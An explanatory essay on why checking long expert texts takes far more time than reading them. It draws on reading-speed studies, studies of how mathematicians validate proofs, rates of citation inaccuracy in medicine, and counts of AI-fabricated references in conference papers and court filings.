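# Verifying long arguments and expert-level text versus reading them

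## What reading a text involves and what checking it involves

Scholarship, law and engineering all depend on people who check what others have written. Journals send manuscripts to referees, courts expect lawyers to have confirmed the cases they cite, and software teams inspect one another's code. In each case, someone reads a long, difficult text and then vouches for it or declines to. Reading a text and checking it well enough to vouch for it are different tasks that take different amounts of time, though they are easy to confuse because they can look the same.

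The difference between reading a text and checking it has mattered more since language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) began producing long, fluent technical prose in minutes. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) argues that the labour of producing a plausible paper used to filter out some unreliable work, and that AI has cut this labour without a comparable reduction in the labour of checking. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes the same imbalance in research done in conversation with an AI system. A derivation or a literature review arrives within moments, but checking it may mean reading the original sources, reproducing a result or running an experiment. As an example of the scale, the paper cites OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts while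 mathematicians were still working through the long proof the company had announced a month before.

### Reading, understanding and checking

Reading a text means going through it once and following what it says. Reading time is how long this takes a competent reader. A reader who understands an argument can also restate it and say which parts are meant to support which. Neither reading nor understanding establishes whether the text is correct. For example, a historian of chemistry can understand every detail of the phlogiston theory, the eighteenth-century account of burning, and know that it is false.

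Checking a claim means doing something whose result would probably be different if the claim were wrong. Suppose a report states, with a reference, that a drug cut hospital admissions by 31% in a 2014 trial, but the trial found 13% and the writer swapped the digits. A reader would take in the sentence as easily as if it were correct, so reading it does not check the figure. Looking up the number in the trial report would probably reveal the swap, so it is a check, even when the figure turns out to be right.

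Each check tests for a particular kind of error. Searching a database for the 2014 trial would expose an invented reference but not the swapped digits. Effort alone is not a check, so someone who reads the sentence slowly three times still has not checked the 31%.

Ordinary reading catches some errors. If the report had claimed a cut of 310%, most readers would have stopped. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) describes how psychologists measured something similar in the first half of the twentieth century. In one speed test, students read 30-word paragraphs, each with a word towards the end that spoiled the sense, and had to tick that word before going on. They read text of primary-school difficulty at about 309 words a minute. In a test of the same design with college-level paragraphs, the pace fell to 212, and in another, with longer paragraphs, it was 154 in 1928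 and 130 in 1978. The harder tests also ran for longer, so the comparison is rough. Still, Miles Tinker, who ran many of the easy tests, objected to the hard ones because normal reading seemed not to be enough to notice the odd word. People catch nonsense at reading speed, but they slow down when the fault is harder to see. A wrong figure that makes perfect sense in context gives them no odd word to notice.

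Watching people read a text is not enough to tell whether they are checking it. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and novice approaches to reading mathematical proofs*, found that mathematicians shift their attention back and forth between consecutive lines of a proof more than undergraduates do. They took this as a sign that mathematicians put more effort into working out the warrants, the often unstated reasons why a line follows from earlier ones. That effort looks like checking, but Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, recorded the eye movements of experts and novices asked either to judge whether a proof was valid or to understand it, and found negligible differences in reading behaviour between the two tasks.

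This is evidence against the idea that readers simply switch from reading to checking. People trying to understand a proof may routinely check it, or those told to validate it may have done little more than follow along. Eye movements cannot separate these possibilities, because a person who looks twice at a line may be testing an inference or only finding their place. Checking is therefore defined by its result rather than by how the person reads. The direct way to learn whether someone was checking is to plant an error in the text and see whether their verdict changes.

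### How fast people read

Brysbaert pooled 190 studies from 1901 to 2019, in which 18,573 adults read silently, and found an average of 238 words a minute. He treats this as the best estimate for English non-fiction; the 144 studies in English alone averaged 236. His estimate for fiction is 260. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. The norm of 300 that textbooks often give seems to rest on short, easy passages and, in one influential case, on ten undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

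The average of 238 words a minute comes mostly from university students reading in their native language, and nearly all of the experimenters asked them easy questions afterwards. (In the 18 studies without questions, the average was 265.) It is therefore the pace at which students follow a text well enough to answer simple questions about it. Brysbaert left out studies of proofreading and of the odd-word task, so the figure reflects almost no searching for errors. It also applies to readers who stay on task. In one experiment, students needed 34 minutes for a textbook chapter in the laboratory and 69 minutes at home, with no difference in comprehension.

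Harder text slows people down. In a 1978 experiment that Brysbaert cites, people read easy passages at 262 words a minute and difficult ones at 182. Much of this gap tracks word length. For English, he estimates reading speed in words a minute by multiplying 238 by 4.6 and dividing by the average number of letters per word. The difficult passages averaged 5.4 letters a word, for which the formula gives 203, above the measured 182. He points out that word length is only a proxy, since two texts with equally long words could easily have very different reading speeds. The difficult passages were still general prose, so people probably read a technical report more slowly than 182 words a minute. For a page of symbolic mathematics, words a minute is hardly a meaningful measure.

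People read more slowly still when they study a text to remember it. Brysbaert suggests about 100 words a minute as a fair estimate for this kind of reading, but the speeds in the studies he lists range from 39 to 171. In one of them, students studied texts at 54 words a minute and read matched texts at 189. The table below converts some of these speeds into times for a 10,000-word text, assuming readers can keep up the pace for that long.

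| Kind of reading | Words a minute | Time for 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy passages | 262 | 38 minutes |
| Average for English non-fiction | 238 | 42 minutes |
| Difficult general prose | 182 | 55 minutes |
| Reading for recall, typical estimate | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Studying, in the experiment with matched texts | 54 | 3 hours 5 minutes |
| Studying textbook chapters at home | 39 | 4 hours 16 minutes |

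None of these times includes checking whether the text is true. A student can spend three hours memorizing a chapter without discovering that it is false. Even for memory, reading slowly does little unless the reader makes use of the extra time. Brysbaert describes an eye-movement study in which readers later wrote summaries. Those who kept returning to headings and the starts of new topics did best, with 83% correct at about 130 words a minute. Those who read straight through at much the same speed did worst, with 66%, compared with 77% for those who read straight through at 231 words a minute.

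Reading faster also reduces understanding. The eye rests on a few letters for about a quarter of a second and then jumps to the next few, and both take time. Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016), in *So much to read, so little time*, used this mechanism to explain why nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Software that flashes words one after another in the same spot removes the jumps, but it has not helped much with longer texts. Readers who used it for the opening chapter of an Orwell novel, with a pause button, averaged about 200 words a minute, roughly the same as people reading the printed page, and scored worse on comprehension.

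People in a hurry skim. Someone who finishes a 40,000-word newspaper in an hour covers 667 words a minute by leaving most of it unread, and Rayner and colleagues remarked that the speed limit for this sort of reading has more to do with turning pages than with reading words. Brysbaert thinks that skimming may consist of bouts of normal reading with leaps in between, in which case skimmers miss whatever they leap over. Longer passages seem to encourage skimming. In *Less is More*, Gordon, Lysecky and Vahid (2023) used reading times recorded by a digital computer-science textbook and found that students read passages of up to 200 words at about 200 words a minute but skimmed those of 600 words or more.

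Experts with a professional interest in the text may behave differently. There had been a debate about whether mathematicians skim a proof before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, tracked the eyes of expert mathematicians reading whole research papers and found no evidence of skimming. A referee who reports having read a paper has quite possibly read all of it, but that is a less safe assumption for a student, or for a manager with a long report and little time.

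### What there is to check

The things in a text that somebody could check fall into three kinds, and each single one of them is an item.

A step of reasoning goes from what the text has already established or assumed to a new statement, and it fails if that statement does not follow. To check the step, the reader has to work out why the statement is supposed to follow and whether that reason holds.

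A citation offers another document as support for a claim. It fails if the document does not exist or does not support the claim. Celik and Al-Hashimi hold that citing a paper for a claim establishes nothing until somebody has read the paper and shown that it contains the evidence.

A calculation can go wrong in its inputs, its method or its arithmetic. The checker has to redo it, at least roughly.

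Reading a text requires only the page and enough background to follow it. Checking it usually requires something that is not on the page, such as a missing reason, a second document or the calculation behind a number.

Ma lists more steps for checking whether a paper's claims hold. The checker has to identify the central claims, which may be worded slightly differently in the abstract and the results, and find the evidence for each. The checker then has to work out the assumptions, including those the author never stated, and test whether the evidence supports the claims. Checking also involves judging the methods and keeping track of limitations that the author concedes in one paragraph and forgets in another.

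Ma attributes much of the work of checking to prose itself. An author has in mind something like a network of claims that depend on evidence and on each other. Writing turns this network into a single sequence of sentences, ordered to suit the reader, and its links become words like "therefore". Each checker must rebuild the network because nobody wrote it down. This is more an argument than a measurement, but it would explain why a well-written paper can be pleasant to read and laborious to check. Ma also notes that a reviewer can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty and importance from the abstract, a figure and some knowledge of the field. That opinion may be sensible even though the reviewer has checked nothing.

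A count of the items to check does not include omissions. If an expert leaves out the one consideration that would overturn the conclusion, there is no step, citation or calculation to inspect, and a reviewer could check every item and miss it.

### Measuring a review

Checking time is the time needed to check every item on which a text's conclusion depends. A review that gets less time than this is a limited review, and two numbers describe how thorough it was. Coverage is the share of the items that the reviewer checks. The detection rate is the chance that a reviewer who checks a flawed item notices the flaw. One can be high while the other is low. For example, a tired referee may check every inference in a proof but miss a third of the flaws, while a specialist may find every flaw in one lemma but leave the other thirty lemmas unchecked.

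When experimenters plant errors in a text and count how many of them reviewers find, they usually can't separate coverage (the share of items a reviewer checks) from detection rate (the share of errors the reviewer catches in those items), because they seldom know which items each reviewer tried to check. Both affect how strongly a pass indicates that a text is sound, meaning how much more often sound texts pass the review than flawed ones do.

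The checking ratio is checking time divided by reading time. A letter that takes five minutes to read and twenty to check has a ratio of 4. For the same checking time, the ratio is about a quarter lower if reading time is calculated at 182 words a minute instead of 238. Comparisons between texts therefore need one fixed speed, and 238 is the best-supported choice even though it overstates how fast people read technical prose. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn against using a text's length to estimate how long it will take to evaluate, since a brief answer may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, and a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess.

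Suppose an expert report of 10,000 words contains 60 steps of reasoning, 80 citations and 20 calculations, and its conclusion depends on all 160 of these items. The numbers are invented but plausible for a technical report with a full set of references. A reviewer who checks 40 of the items has a coverage of 25%. Reading the report once at 238 words a minute takes about 42 minutes, or about 16 seconds per item. That is enough time to read a sentence that cites a source, but not to find and open the source.

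## Checking the reasoning step by step

Of the 160 items in the invented expert report, 60 were steps of reasoning, which give a checker the least information. A citation names the document to open, and a calculation usually shows some of its numbers, but a step of reasoning is often just a statement and the word "so".

### What a checker does with one step

A checker first finds what the step rests on, which may be the previous sentence, a definition twenty pages back or an unstated assumption. The checker then supplies the warrant, the reason the support justifies the conclusion. Inglis and Alcock, who take the term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, split this work into deciding whether the step needs a warrant, inferring which one the author intended, and judging whether it holds. The checker can test a warrant by looking for a counterexample, a case where the support is true and the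 conclusion false. The checker also compares the conclusion with its support, because an author who has shown something for most cases can easily claim it for all.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to judge each of the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that language models had produced for recent mathematics competition problems. Their detailed instructions said that if a step invoked a theorem, annotators had to confirm that the theorem's assumptions held in that case and that the solution applied its consequence correctly. If a solution claimed that a second case followed "by a similar argument", they had to establish that the earlier argument carried over.

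When a proof left out a case, the annotators had no step to mark, so the instructions told them to mark the step that drew the conclusion. One example was a proof that covers only positive integers but claims a result for all positive numbers. This rule lets a reviewer catch some omissions by checking a written step, although the reviewer still has to think of the numbers between the integers.

### A flawed argument that reads smoothly

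Inglis and Alcock used the following argument, reworded here, in their 2012 experiment. It is supposed to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do.

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, and list them all.
2. Multiply the listed primes together, add 4, and call the result *a*.
3. Then *a* leaves remainder 1 on division by 4.
4. Any number that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1.
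5. No prime on the list divides *a*, because each of them divides the product but not the 4.
6. So *a* leaves remainder 1 and yet has no prime factor that does. This is a contradiction, so the list cannot be complete.

Step 3 relies on step 2 and on the unstated warrant that if numbers each leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, so does their product, and adding 4 doesn't change the remainder. This warrant holds. For example, 5 × 13 is 65, which is one more than 64. Step 5 also has an unstated warrant, that a prime dividing both *a* and the product must divide their difference, which is 4. The only prime that divides 4 is 2, which is not on the list.

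Step 4 comes with no justification, so the checker has to find one. An obvious approach is to assume that all the prime factors leave remainder 3 and look for a contradiction. There is none, because two numbers that leave remainder 3 can multiply to one that leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, since it leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor is 3.

The step is easy to accept because a very similar statement is true. Any number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 3, and textbooks use this to prove that there are infinitely many such primes. A reader who half remembers this result may mistake the step for it.

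Without step 4, the argument shows only that *a* has some prime factor missing from the list, and that factor may leave remainder 3. This happens with short lists. If 5 were the only prime of the required kind, *a* would be 9, which is 3 × 3. If the list were 5 and 13, *a* would be 69, which is 3 × 23. In both cases, every prime factor leaves remainder 3.

The theorem is true, so looking up the conclusion would not reveal the flaw. All 12 mathematicians who saw this argument rejected it, but 8 of the 18 students accepted it.

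### How mathematicians check a step

The students in that experiment were first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University, and the mathematicians were active researchers there. Each person judged six short arguments, with no time limit, on a screen with hidden cameras that recorded where they looked. Three of the arguments contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected these every time, but the students accepted them in 28 of 54 judgments, which is no better than chance.

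Reading time does not explain this gap, because the two groups' totals did not differ significantly. But students spent 55% of their time looking at formulae, compared with 45% for mathematicians, and mathematicians moved their eyes between lines 79 times per argument, compared with 53 for students.

In the argument about primes, Inglis and Alcock also counted how often people went back from a line to the previous one and then returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where the step needed a warrant than where it needed none, and students 5.0 more times. Because six of the transitions needed a warrant and only two did not, a surplus alone means little. The relevant evidence is the difference between the groups, which only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046) and comes from a single argument.

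In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) studied what people think while they check a line. Eight mathematicians at an American regional university thought aloud while they judged arguments in number theory, a field none of them did research in. They began with four arguments that students had supposedly written, then had 45 minutes for up to four harder ones of the sort a mathematician might send to an expository journal. Five of the eight got through only two of the harder arguments.

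In total, the mathematicians read 225 assertions whose validity they could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 immediately and without comment, rejected 20, and could not decide about six. They doubted the other 77 at first but accepted them after some work. The table shows how they settled those doubts.

| How the mathematician settled the doubt | Assertions |
|---|---|
| Constructed a proof of the step, complete in all but presentation | 15 |
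| Gave an informal reason without working out the details | 33 |
| Relied on examples | 19 |
| Some other way | 10 |

One of the doubtful assertions was that a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 cannot be a perfect square. One mathematician squared a general odd number, 2k + 1, and found that the result always leaves remainder 1. Another squared 5, 6, 7, 8 and 24, got only remainders of 0 and 1, and accepted the assertion. In six other cases, a mathematician accepted an assertion after looking for a counterexample and finding none, and in two cases a single example was enough.

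Trying examples is a useful check if a false claim would fail in many cases. The false step about primes fails at 9, so anyone who tried a few numbers would probably have caught it. The same check would probably miss a claim that fails once in a million cases. Weber suggests that the mathematicians may have settled for high confidence in a step rather than certainty, or may have seen how to turn their examples into a proof.

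The 122 assertions accepted in silence are harder to interpret. Experts may recognise a sound step as quickly as they read it, or they may have accepted some steps without checking them. A think-aloud study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Mathematicians' accounts of their own checking are not always reliable either. Several of Weber's participants said they look over the whole proof before checking individual lines. Inglis and Alcock found that mathematicians, on average, first looked at the last line of an argument halfway through their time on it. One of these mathematicians said afterwards that she normally scans a proof first, but her recorded eye movements did not match this.

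How hard readers check a step also depends on who wrote it. Six of Weber's eight participants said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. One said that when the author is a mathematician, he assumes the steps are probably right and works hard to justify them. He also said he would probably just believe a published proof in a field he did not know. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* reports that nine mathematicians, interviewed about six arguments, evaluated identical arguments differently depending on whether the supposed author was a fellow mathematician or an undergraduate.

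### When experts disagree about a step

Three of Inglis and Alcock's six arguments had no clear mistake, and on these the 12 mathematicians split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6. A group of 12 is too small to show much about the profession, so Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether one argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013). This larger group also disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the argument than pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, but most who accepted it kept their verdict after hearing an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

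If the mathematicians who accepted the proof had merely overlooked a flaw, many of them would presumably have changed their minds once somebody pointed it out. Not many did, which suggests that the two sides had different standards for a proof. Inglis and colleagues also conclude that contemporary mathematicians share no single standard of validity.

Later evidence suggests that the disagreement is narrower than this. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus on the typical ones. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that over 98% accepted each of two textbook-style proofs, and over 98% rejected an argument based only on examples. The mathematicians were split on the other two, with 62% accepting a proof that relied on a computer and 39% accepting a purely visual one.

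Mathematicians can see the same gap in a proof and disagree about whether it makes the proof invalid, as they did with one of Weber's student arguments. The argument goes straight from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". This step is correct because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. (With 4 the step fails, because 6 × 6 is a multiple of 4 and 6 is not.) All eight mathematicians noticed that the argument didn't justify the step. Five called the proof invalid, two called it valid and one would not decide, mostly because they did not know whether a student at that stage could take the theorem for granted.

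So they agreed that the step was true and disagreed about how much the author could leave out. This disagreement does little harm to a reader who only needs to know whether the conclusion is right, but it is more of a problem for outsiders who see only the verdict, because "invalid" may mean either that a step is false or that the author should have added a sentence.

### Rebuilding the argument from prose

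Steps also depend on more than the line before them. In the argument about primes, step 6 needs steps 3, 4 and 5 together, but the word "so" does not show which steps it relies on. This is a small example of how, as Ma describes, writing turns a network of claims into a single sequence of sentences. Ma adds that the author structures the argument once, but every referee and later reader has to rebuild the network. An author who has an AI system write the paper may never have worked out the network, in which case the checker is trying to recover something that never existed.

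The eye-tracking results give this account little direct support. In the argument about primes, nearly all eye movements between lines went to a neighbouring line, and only three kinds of longer jump happened more than once per reader on average. But people can hold a nine-line argument in their heads, unlike a forty-page paper.

Ma proposes that authors publish the network alongside the paper as a "blueprint". This is a graph whose nodes are claims, pieces of evidence, assumptions and definitions, with labelled links showing which nodes support or contradict others. A reviewer can pick one claim, look at what supports it and attach an objection there for the author to answer. When premises support a conclusion only together, a special node joins them. For example, Ma's claim that the old filters on unreliable papers have weakened needs three premises together: that papers used to take a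 lot of work to produce, that they no longer do, and that checking them has not become easier to the same degree.

The prototype comes with software that warns authors about gaps in the structure, such as a claim they have marked as supported although nothing supports it. An accurate blueprint of the argument about primes would either trigger this warning at step 4 or mark the step as an assumption, so a reviewer would know to check it.

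The idea comes from a tool mathematicians use to plan formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step. They split a long proof into small statements, and contributors, some of them not experts, each work on one. Ordinary research has no such computer check, so in Ma's version the reviewer still has to judge whether each link holds.

Writing a blueprint is extra work for the author. Deciding how to divide an argument takes expert judgment, and good divisions differ from field to field. A careless author can also hide the hard part inside one large node. Ma thinks earlier schemes for structured publishing stalled largely because authors did the extra work and got nothing in return. Ma expects AI agents to take over much of this work, but concedes that people can also use AI to generate a plausible blueprint for a worthless paper. Nobody has shown yet that blueprints save checkers time.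 Ma calls this a hypothesis and proposes to test it by comparing how many errors reviewers find, and how long they take, with and without a blueprint.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, had proposed something similar for mathematical proofs in *How to Write a Proof* (1995). His structured proofs begin with a short list of numbered steps. Each step has its own proof, which is either another list of smaller numbered steps or, at the lowest level, a sentence naming the earlier facts that the step uses. The checker therefore doesn't have to search for what a step depends on. Lamport's rule of thumb was to keep dividing until the smallest statements seem obvious, and then go one level further.

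His reason for the extra level was that people overlook errors in steps that seem obvious. He described finding an error in a half-page proof from a standard topology textbook while expanding it for a class. Years later, he went back to it for an example of a convincing but incorrect proof, reread it several times and could see nothing wrong. When he began to rewrite it as a structured proof, he found the error again within minutes.

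Lamport also wrote that anecdotal evidence suggests as many as a third of the papers in mathematical journals contain mistakes, including false theorems. People often repeat this figure, but he did not get it by counting, so it cannot serve as an error rate. It also does not show how many of the mistakes an author could easily repair.

The usual objection to structured proofs is that they are long to write and dull to read. Lamport answered that a reader who wants only the outline can stop at the upper levels. Authors still have to write down every warrant, though, and few mathematicians have adopted the style. Much of the added length consists of warrants that a checker would otherwise have to supply, so a structured proof may take longer to read in full but less time to check, which would lower its checking ratio. More detail may stop helping at some point, since Inglis and Alcock warn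 that readers who have no warrants left to infer may engage less with the text.

### How long one step takes

The 2025 competition solutions provide a figure for the time per step. Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and the longest took up to four hours. A solution had 9.3 steps on average, so grading took a little under 10 minutes a step. Reviewers then spent an average of 63 minutes on each solution, which brings the total to about 16 minutes a step. (Three rounds of review followed the grading, and the 63 minutes probably cover all of them, because 153 minutes for each of 200 solutions comes to 510 hours and the project reports "over 500 hours" of labour.)

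Some features of the project made the work faster than ordinary checking. The annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. They also had to mark every step that depended on an earlier error as incorrect, which probably took little time once they had found the error. But they had to document every mistake, however minor, and the problems came from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad.

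The experiments on easier arguments allow rough comparisons. Six of Weber's participants finished the student arguments in under 10 minutes, and the other two took no more than 20. Adding 45 minutes per participant for the harder arguments gives a total of at most about 460 minutes for 225 assertions, or about two minutes per assertion. In the eye-tracking experiment, the mathematicians looked at the six arguments for roughly 13 minutes in total, or about 20 seconds for each of some 40 lines.

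| Study | What people checked | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Inglis and Alcock | Short arguments at undergraduate level | About 20 seconds a line |
| Weber | Number theory, from student exercises to journal notes | At most about 2 minutes an assertion |
| Pandit and colleagues, grading only | AI-written solutions to competition problems | About 10 minutes |
| Pandit and colleagues, with review | The same solutions | About 16 minutes |

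These studies divided arguments into steps differently, so the range from 20 seconds to 10 minutes reflects the size of the steps as well as their difficulty. A single step in a competition solution can contain several inferences that Weber would have counted separately.

For expert-level text, 10 minutes a step is a reasonable working figure, or 2 minutes for material the checker finds fairly easy. Applying either figure outside mathematics is an assumption. A counterexample can disprove a claim about numbers in seconds, but a step in a policy report may rest on a warrant such as "what worked in one hospital will work in others", which no single case refutes. At 10 minutes a step, checking the 60 steps in the invented report would take 10 hours, about 14 times as long as reading it. At 2 minutes a step, it would take 2 hours, about three times as long as reading.

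## Checking the citations

The invented expert report has 160 items, and 80 of them are citations. Checking a citation means finding out whether the source exists, whether it says what the text claims, and whether that supports the author's point. These three checks take very different amounts of work.

### Three checks on one citation

The report might cite the earlier drug trial, with its 31% cut in hospital admissions, as support for recommending the drug to everyone over 75.

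To check that a cited trial exists, the checker searches a database for the paper's title and compares the authors, journal and year with those in the reference. This takes seconds if the trial is real and the reference is accurate. It takes longer when nothing comes up, because the reference may be invented, the title may contain a typo, or the database may not cover the journal.

The content check requires opening the trial report and finding the figure. If the abstract gives 13%, this takes a minute or two. But trial reports often give several figures for the same outcome, such as one for all patients and another for those who finished the treatment. The 31% may also come from a table near the end, so ten minutes is a fair guess for the check.

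Suppose the 31% is correct. In the support check, the reader decides whether it justifies the recommendation. That depends on whether the trial included anyone over 75, whether there were enough admissions for a 31% cut to mean much, whether later trials found the same, and whether the journal has published a correction. A specialist might answer all this from memory in a few minutes, but someone who has to find and read the later trials could easily spend an hour.

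Software is good at the existence check because it can look up the source in a database. A content check requires the full text of the source and a judgment about whether two differently worded statements mean the same thing. A support check also requires knowing what the author is trying to establish and what else researchers have found. Ma cites benchmarks in which checking a single claim against a paper's abstract became much harder once the system had to search the wider literature for evidence.

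Even checking whether a cited work exists still requires a person to make the final check. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education research, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed by hand that 30 were fabricated. Some of the other 434 may also be fabricated, since the count includes only confirmed cases.

### How often citations misstate their sources

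Medical researchers have compared published claims with their cited sources since the 1980s. An early study found an article stating that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but citing sources that did not mention the syndrome. Another citation referred to "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Researchers in this field would call the Korsakoff error major, because the sources do not support the claim, and the abscess error minor.

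*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies of this kind, and *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) added 18 more.

| | 2015 analysis | 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Studies pooled | 28 | 46 |
| Any error | 25.4% | 16.9% |
| Major errors | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Minor errors | 11.5% | 7.8% |

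The fall from 25.4% to 16.9% comes from a change in the calculation, not from authors becoming more careful. The 2015 analysis mostly divided the number of errors by the number of references. This inflates the rate, because an article cites each of its references about 1.6 times on average, and any of those citations can be wrong. The update divides by the number of citations in the text, estimating it where a study did not report it. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the original 28 studies this way, they got 17.0%. They found no trend in the error rate over four decades. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, also corrected the denominator, and estimated that 14.5% of cited claims in original research articles were inaccurate.

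Error rates in the individual studies in the 2015 analysis varied widely around the average, from 6.7% to 83%. Some of this variation probably reflects differences in judgment. Two people rating the same citations usually agree fairly well, but in the one study that rated major and minor errors separately, agreement on minor errors was poor. The 8% figure for major errors is therefore the more reliable one.

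If the rates for medical journals applied to the invented report, 13 or 14 of its 80 citations would contain an error, and about six would have no support in the source. In a 2020 study, Baethge judged 21% of wrong citations to be highly important to the paper's message and 5% to be negligible. Baethge and Jergas add that a paper can still be right when some of its citations are wrong.

These rates come almost entirely from content checks. Jergas and Baethge point out that a source can agree with the sentence that cites it and still be inadequate, for example because other researchers could not replicate its result. They mention a count in which 4.2% of articles in high-impact medical journals later received an error report. They also mention an obviously absurd study from the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. A third of the papers citing it treated it as serious science.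 A content check would have passed those citations, because the study does say what they claim.

The errors may arise partly because authors cite papers they have not read. Jergas and Baethge describe an estimate that authors in physics copy 70–90% of their citations from other papers, based on how misprints spread between reference lists. However, an author who copies a reference may still have read the paper.

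### References to papers that do not exist

Careless authors usually misstate or copy references to real papers. Language models can also produce what researchers call hallucinated references, which list authors, a journal and page numbers but match no publication.

The best-known count of invented references is from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 accepted papers and listed 100 invented references in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. They work for GPTZero, which makes the software they used, so they had a commercial interest in finding many. But the list shows each reference and what is wrong with it, so anyone can repeat the check.

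Press coverage of the NeurIPS papers is based on this one scan. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports 51 affected papers, and Fortune (2026) reports 53. GPTZero's page contains both figures. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, noticed the discrepancy and used 53, the number given for the table of invented references. That is about 1% of the papers scanned. Each paper had at least three reviewers, so these 53 papers went through at least 159 reviews and were still published with the invented references.

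Of the 100 references, Ansari classed 66 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. One of the mixtures names nine engineers who did publish a paper together in 2020, but gives the wrong title, volume and page numbers. A reviewer who knew the names might well have accepted it. In four cases, the main fault was a working identifier that belonged to another paper, so a reviewer who clicked the link would have reached a real article and might not have noticed it was the wrong one.

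Ansari argues that the references got through because each combined several kinds of deception. He reports that all 100 did so, but he set out to give every reference both a primary and a secondary category, so that result largely follows from his method. His argument also doesn't explain how references whose author is "Firstname Lastname" got through, since a reviewer could notice those without a database. It seems more likely that most reviewers did not read the reference lists, or read them only to see whether important papers were missing.

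Other counts suggest that the number is rising:

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.
- *Testing Our Foundations* found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the main computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.
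- Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated, conservatively, that authors had included 146,932 invented ones in 2025 alone. Moderators of preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of them.

Invented references are still much rarer than misstated sources. Assuming the NeurIPS papers had 50 references each, the 100 confirmed inventions amount to about one reference in 2,400. The medical studies found a major error in about one citation in 12. The rates come from different fields, and the NeurIPS figure is a minimum, but the gap is so large that real papers that do not support the claim are the bigger concern for readers. Invented references probably get more attention because software can find them.

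Conferences have responded by holding authors responsible. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) ran an automated check on the final versions of papers accepted for its 2026 conference, and senior organisers reviewed everything the software flagged. According to ACL's statement, over 100 papers cited literature that did not exist, and the organisers rejected them all. Reviewers had caught many other papers with such references at an earlier stage. The 2026 NeurIPS guidelines make authors fully responsible for their references, including those an AI system helped to write, and require them to verify citations.

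Computer scientists disagree about whether rejection is a fair penalty. In *machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) asked what one invented reference reveals about the rest of a paper. Such a reference shows that nobody checked it properly. That is a reason to doubt that the authors checked the other work they delegated, but it does not show that the experiments are wrong.

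### Invented cases in court and the verification-value paradox

Lawyers have had the same problem since 2023. The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *CFLP GenAI Fake Law and Fallout Report* (2025) draws on official records of 520 proceedings in ten countries and territories between January 2023 and September 2025 that involved the use or suspected use of generative AI. Some of the uses were proper, so 520 is not a count of invented cases.

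In 2023, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers for citing cases an AI system had made up, and a judge in Pennsylvania ordered lawyers to certify their use of AI. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) mentions both and argues that lawyers now check AI drafts because being caught is worse for them than the work of checking. That may be true of most lawyers, but the argument is based on incentives, not on a count of who checks.

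Rules differ on how much a lawyer must check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) compares a model rule for judges with Opinion 512, ethics guidance from the American Bar Association. The model rule requires careful review of AI-assisted filings, while Opinion 512 allows less checking if earlier tests of the tool give the lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on it. Few lawyers can run such tests, and the results may not hold for the next task or the next version of the tool. A lawyer without test results has to check everything or accept the risk of errors.

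Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, thinks that this can wipe out the benefit of using AI. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the more time AI saves in legal work, the greater the need to check its output by hand, so that the net value is often negligible. Austin, in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, a blog post named after the paper, gives the idea as a formula:

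Net value of AI = efficiency gains − verification costs

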